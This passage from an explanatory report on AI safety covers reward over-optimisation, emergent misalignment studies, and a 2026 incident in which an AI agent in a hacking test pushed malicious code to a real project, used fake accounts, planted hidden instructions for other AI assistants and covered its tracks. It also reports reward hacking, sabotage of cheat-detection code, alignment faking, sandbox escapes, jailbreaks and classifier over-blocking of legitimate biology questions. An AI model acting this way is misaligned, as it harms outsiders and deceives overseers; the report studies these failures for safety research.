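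*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

The second term penalizes the new model for drifting from the starting model. If the new model is ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β points. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on ordinary answers, so its scores for very strange ones are unreliable.

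A smaller β lets training change the model's answer probabilities more. In theory, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A two-point advantage in *r* multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 7 when β is 1, and by almost 500 million when β is 0.1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works well enough that it became standard. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

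The reward model is also limited by its data. The formula assumes that answers lie on a single scale of quality. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other. The reward model will score the first answer about 0.4 points higher, just as it would if every rater slightly preferred it. The model also learns to predict which answers raters choose, and raters don't always choose what is true or useful.

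### When the objective is right but the system learns something else

The boat agent did what its score rewarded, so its designers could fix it by changing the score. Other failures occur even when the score is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game which rewards only reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the right-hand end, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before.

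"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned identical rewards in every training level, so training scores could not show which goal the system had learned. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels helped, but a better reward would not have helped.

It is often hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred in a language model. If a chatbot flatters its users, the raters may have rewarded flattery, or they may have rewarded friendly answers to people who deserved praise, and the model may have learned from those answers to praise everyone. Telling these apart requires a close look at the training data, which companies seldom publish.

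### Why a good proxy gets worse under pressure

A reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Even a decent proxy becomes misleading once a system selects strongly for high scores.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus a measurement error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

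Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score is about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of any high score, and the winner's true quality is only about 1.8.

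The program has selected for favorable errors in the score as much as for quality. The winner is still much better than a typical answer, but anyone who trusts the score will think the improvement is twice as large as it is. A noisier score makes this worse. If the error's variance were four times that of quality, the measured gain would rise to 5.6 and the true gain would fall to 1.1.

In this example, searching through more answers never lowers true quality, but that result depends on the bell curve. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a trick, such as invented references presented confidently, that adds ten points to its score regardless of quality. Ten answers will usually contain no trick, and the true gain from picking the best of them is about 1.0. A hundred answers will probably include at least one with the trick, which will then score highest, and the true gain falls to about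 0.8.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed a similar decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the small ones. The scores from the small models kept rising, but those from the large model rose and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the large model's score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

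The drift penalty is an incomplete defence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model makes extreme errors often enough, a model trained on it can score arbitrarily high with almost no drift and without any gain in true quality. The reward models they tested did not seem to make errors of this kind.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, an example of over-optimisation in a public product. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

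### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Training a model on one bad habit can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, were misaligned, and some recommended enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

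The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original training made the model more like a character who would secretly harm a user, and that this character also has unpleasant views about power.

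Two follow-ups support and extend this account. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters in the training text, that they could use to increase or reduce the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour, so the effect may be easy to reverse once somebody has noticed it.

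In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary coding training could have a similar effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with the code that signals success before any test had run.

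As the model learned to cheat, other misbehaviour also rose. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

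One of the most effective remedies was to add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misalignment fell by 75–90%. This fits the "character" explanation, under which learning to cheat with permission wouldn't make a model more like a cheat in other ways. But the study can't show how often normal training produces this kind of misalignment, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks.

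### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The agent's task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

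In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and it tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

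The test was partly at fault. UK AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a badly configured prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore treats the attack as partly a failure of alignment, which it defines to include respecting the limits a model has been given.

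During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its human targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Software for long tasks periodically replaces the full record of an agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

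After about four additions, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack, so they somewhat overstate how often it would have completed one.

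Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all from Anthropic, still showed a clear mismatch between their words and actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Its most common argument was that the maintainer must be a planted AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors.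 The researchers suspect that training had favoured reasoning that helps to complete tasks, whether or not it is sound, which would be reward hacking applied to beliefs. They could not check this because they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not try.

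| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
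| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops only because of practical obstacles may attack once it is skilled enough to overcome them. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, since in 89% of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

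The newer Anthropic models look much better in the simulations, but they also noticed more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The simulations can't show which explanation is right, because both predict good behaviour when a model recognises the test.

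### Supervising work that people cannot check

Preference training depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, which can be difficult even on a simple task. When OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, the robot sometimes placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. People comparing two long computer programs or two unfamiliar proofs can be misled in a similar way.

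Reading a model's reasoning helps supervisors, but the reasoning may also mislead them. Anthropic investigated incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In some of them, it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when Claude was actually online. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company concluded that its automated monitor would probably have missed one attack by Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

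One proposed remedy is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a weaker judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Each system gains by pointing out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge does not need to find them. The proposal relies on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

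Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges find the right answer in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judges had not read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging because it might instead have made the debaters better at misleading them.

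The judges in this experiment could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. That setting is closer to the case that worries safety researchers, in which a supervisor can see all of an expert's work but can't follow it.

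Another objection to debate, a theoretical one, is that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater might know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show the judge why. Debate therefore seems most useful for errors that are easy to see once someone has found them, such as the claim that an instruction file proves a programmer is fake.

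### Putting intended behaviour in writing

Raters and AI judges both need to know what counts as a good answer, so developers write guidelines. OpenAI publishes its guidelines as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company rewrote the document in October 2026 because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

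The new version rests on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

- **Faithfulness to human intent**, the foundation of the others, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimisation** means keeping within firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency** mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it has done and how sure it is.
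- **Human agency** means leaving people better able to think things through, make their own decisions and carry them out.
- **Care** means taking account of the situation of anyone affected, respecting social and professional norms where they apply, and producing dependable work.

People's intentions can conflict, so the document also contains a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within whatever the developer allows. For example, if a developer restricts a cooking assistant to food, a user ordinarily can't get tax advice from it. A new section explains how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

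General values cover more situations than specific rules, but it is harder to check whether a model has followed them. Anyone can see whether an answer exceeded a word limit, but reasonable people may disagree about whether it showed care. Worked examples could narrow this disagreement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that in many of the spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when values conflict. He finds the new spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, which he considers solid.

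Developers still have to train a model to follow such a document. They can give it to human raters as instructions, or have a model compare answers against it, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did with a list of principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Both methods produce another score, with errors that a model can learn to exploit. A model can also learn the rules without reliably following them. In the replays of the July attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos 5, could identify that continuing would harm a real person, but often continued.

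## Keeping systems reliable under unusual inputs, attack and misuse

A model can pursue the right goal in ordinary conditions and still fail on inputs its developers did not expect. Robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs helps prevent accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading a sign in fog. It also helps prevent misuse, because people who want a chatbot's help with a crime look for inputs that make its safety training fail.

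### Why models fail outside their training data

Training lowers a model's average error on a particular set of examples. Statisticians describe the source of those examples as a *distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible input. *Distribution shift* occurs when the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution.

High average accuracy can hide failures on rare inputs. If one training picture in a thousand shows fog, a vision system that gets every foggy picture wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct these errors. In a city where a fifth of the pictures are foggy, the same system fails at least a fifth of the time.

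Models also learn cues that happen to work in the training data. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a label in the corner of the image. A model trained there may learn to predict pneumonia partly from the label. It will do well on new images from the same hospital, so an ordinary test won't reveal the problem, but it will do worse at a hospital that uses one machine for everybody.

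Safety tools can have similar trouble. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes *classifiers*, smaller models that screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous content. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry exam and 26% in a more advanced one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests the questions were difficult as well as unfamiliar.

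### How adversarial training works

Distribution shift happens by accident, but an attacker can look for the inputs on which a model does worst. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after changes too small for a person to notice. Tiny changes can add up because even a 32-by-32-pixel picture contains 3,072 colour values that an attacker can adjust.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defender's aim as a single formula:

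min over *θ* of E₍*x*,*y*₎ [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

- *x* is an input, such as a picture, and *y* is its correct label.
- *θ* is the model's parameters.
- *δ* is a change to the picture, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a small fixed amount.
- *L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives the wrong label.
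- "Max" picks the change in *S* that does the most damage to that picture.
- E averages the result over the distribution of pictures and labels.
- "Min" picks the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

Ordinary training is the special case of adversarial training in which the attacker can't change anything. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a clean picture and 3.0 on the worst altered version, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training favours the first model, while adversarial training favours the second despite its higher loss on the clean picture.

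The training program alters a picture in small steps that each increase the model's loss, then adjusts the model to label the altered picture correctly. It has to repeat the search for damaging changes throughout training because the most damaging change depends on the model's current parameters.

Mądry and colleagues' best model identified more than 89% of handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried. Accuracy under attack was only 46% on small colour photographs in ten categories. Resisting attacks also took a much larger network than classifying unaltered pictures did.

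If the loss is low for every change in *S*, no permitted attack can work. But nobody can try every change, so researchers have to search for damaging ones and may miss some. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several pictures and never found a much more damaging change, which is good evidence but not proof that none exists. Low loss throughout *S* also doesn't rule out attacks that use changes outside *S*, such as a sticker on a road sign.

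*S* is hard even to define for language models. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but reverses its meaning, while two requests for the same dangerous information may have no words in common. Developers can train a model on the attacks they know about but have no equivalent of the small fixed limit on each pixel.

### Layers of protection against misuse

Hostile inputs to language models include jailbreaks and *prompt injections*. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it while working for another person may follow them. Developers can't block all of these inputs, so they put several safeguards between a malicious user and a harmful result.

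The innermost safeguard is training the model to refuse, which works on most plain requests but not on every jailbreak.

Classifiers add a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. They examine the user's request, the model's answer or both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Anthropic in which a first check that uses little compute examines all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second check that uses more. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, whereas an earlier one had refused 0.38%.

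Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers with a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most dangerous questions in a subject. None found one that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, experts outside the paid testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The classifiers seem to make attacks much harder but not impossible.

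Comparisons between versions are also unreliable because serious failures are rare. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on a newer one. The rate fell by about half, but even if the newer design were no better, testers would have about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubts that even UK AISI is close to the limit of what attackers could find.

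Classifiers also have to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones that look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from components of snake venom. At launch, classifiers blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions, and the system passed those questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, but Fable 5 still did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design.

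Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, including requests that seem harmless individually. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. One case included a request for help making a virus more harmful, according to the Florida radio station WDBO (2026). But monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered, and a banned user can open another account or switch to another company's model.

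Developers can also limit who gets access. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified life scientists looser safeguards, and OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These limits fail when the company vets people badly or someone obtains another person's credentials.

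Layers of defense help most when they fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three. But one mistake can disable several layers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both Anthropic's biological classifiers and the logging of suspicious conversations for about 50,000 outside contractors who were rating its models. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors also had weak vetting. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

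### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 100,000 is harmful. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 |

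Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 flags are correct, or about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would raise that share to about 50%, while catching the one missed harmful request would hardly change it.

Cunningham and colleagues' classifier, which flags 0.05% of traffic, would have the same problem. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of its flags could be correct. That may be acceptable if flagged questions are only sent to a weaker model, but such flags would be a poor basis for banning people or reporting them to the police.

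Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than one. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), which raises them from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. If a second flag were independent of the first, it would raise the odds to about 10 to 1. But flags on the same account are seldom independent. A chemistry student who sets off the classifier once with an advanced question will probably do so again, so people still have to read the conversations.

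When Anthropic reviewed the unfiltered contractor conversations, a model searched all 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clear misuse. That is reassuring about the flagged transcripts but doesn't show how many harmful ones the model missed.

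### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

The more a model could help someone do harm, the more these safeguards matter. A model that does well on written biology questions may still be little use to a beginner doing lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does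 not cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, so there was no sign of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

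With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit for the average novice in 2025, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

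The trial is weaker evidence about the people who might build a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A determined group might include trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. AI might help with these steps, or they might stop an attacker altogether. Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples of models' guidance in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* to argue that the models could already help motivated users develop biological weapons. The trial is a reason to doubt that good guidance is enough for a beginner, but it didn't test more skilled users.

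Models have also improved since the trial. By July 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the stronger Mythos 5 had not reached the company's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

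These ratings rest largely on a company's tests of its own products. Anthropic has also changed its higher threshold from models that "significantly help" such groups to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to commission independent risk assessments and run more evaluations with human participants. The laboratory trial has not been repeated with current models, so the 2025 result can't rule out a larger benefit from them.

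### Stolen weights and open weights

Most safeguards run on the developer's computers, separately from the model. Anyone who steals the model's *weights*, the file of numbers that training produced, can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or access limits. A stolen copy still has the effects of refusal training, which are stored in the weights, but further training can remove them.

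RAND, an American research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers backed by governments. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that RAND had assessed OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below level 3, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND did not have access to the company's internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic described government hackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards.

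A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. It can collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them, a method called *distillation*. The copy may pick up dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

Open-weight models raise the same problem without a theft. Researchers can study them and businesses can adapt them, but anyone can also remove their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It also warns that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total increase is 63%.

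Some researchers are trying to build safeguards into the weights. One approach trains a model so that removing its safeguards would take almost as much work as training it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that this is promising but hard to make reliable. Another approach filters dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data so the model never learns them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering prevents misuse more robustly, but calls the methods for open-weight models immature. A capable model may also be able to use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt.

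A fair test of an open-weight model would measure what it can do after a skilled person has tried to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says such tests are uncommon, and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. *International AI Safety Report 2025* says open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. Without better safeguards, anyone could therefore soon download models with abilities that companies now use classifiers to restrict.

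## Testing models and examining how they work

Companies rely on *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to decide which models need classifiers and restricted access. Experts in a later survey ranked research on evaluations highly. Most evaluations use only a model's inputs and outputs. *Interpretability* research tries to explain the outputs by studying the model's internal computation, which might reveal problems that no test triggered.

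### Capability and propensity

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, and a *propensity evaluation* measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a locksmith has the capability to break into most houses but usually not the propensity.

Testers set up capability and propensity evaluations differently. To measure a dangerous capability, they often undo the model's training to refuse, give it good tools and let it try several times, because a determined attacker might do the same. To measure a propensity, they need to test the model as people will use it, in a situation that doesn't push it towards either choice.

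In November 2026, Anthropic ran a capability evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 in biology. Teams used the model for a research task on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the model's *system card*, a developer's account of its tests of a new model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

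The figures for time saved are people's estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working unaided. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, and better software might have raised their scores. This is a general problem with capability evaluations, since a model may fail at something it can do only because the testers didn't get the best out of it.

One of Anthropic's propensity evaluations used a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did this less. Help Net Security gives the rates as 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The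 fall from 39% is large, but the difference between the two newest models could easily be chance, since it would be only 31 cases against 33 if each model were tested on 1,000 scenarios.

A program can detect that an agent opened a forbidden file, but it can't easily detect flattery or recklessness. For these, developers usually have another model read each transcript and score it against written criteria. A model can do better than others on some criteria and worse on others, which a single score for "alignment" would hide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits.

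### From test results to a release

Developers usually set capability thresholds in advance and attach safeguards to each one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could help people make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the experts needed to develop new ones.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for its Fable models.

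Test results can also affect who gets access to a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

These decisions still involve a lot of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. He disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research. In its September assessment, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate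 is too close to 2, and too uncertain, to show whether the pace has doubled.

Sometimes a test can't support a decision. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people.

Outside testers provide a partial check. UK AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research and development. METR received no payment for this work, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit METR's summary before METR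 approved the final text.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would get through 1,000 independent trials without a failure about one time in twenty, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. A clean result therefore rules out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. Over a billion uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million failures.

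After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would therefore take about 3 million trials without a failure, which is rarely practical when each trial is a long task for an agent.

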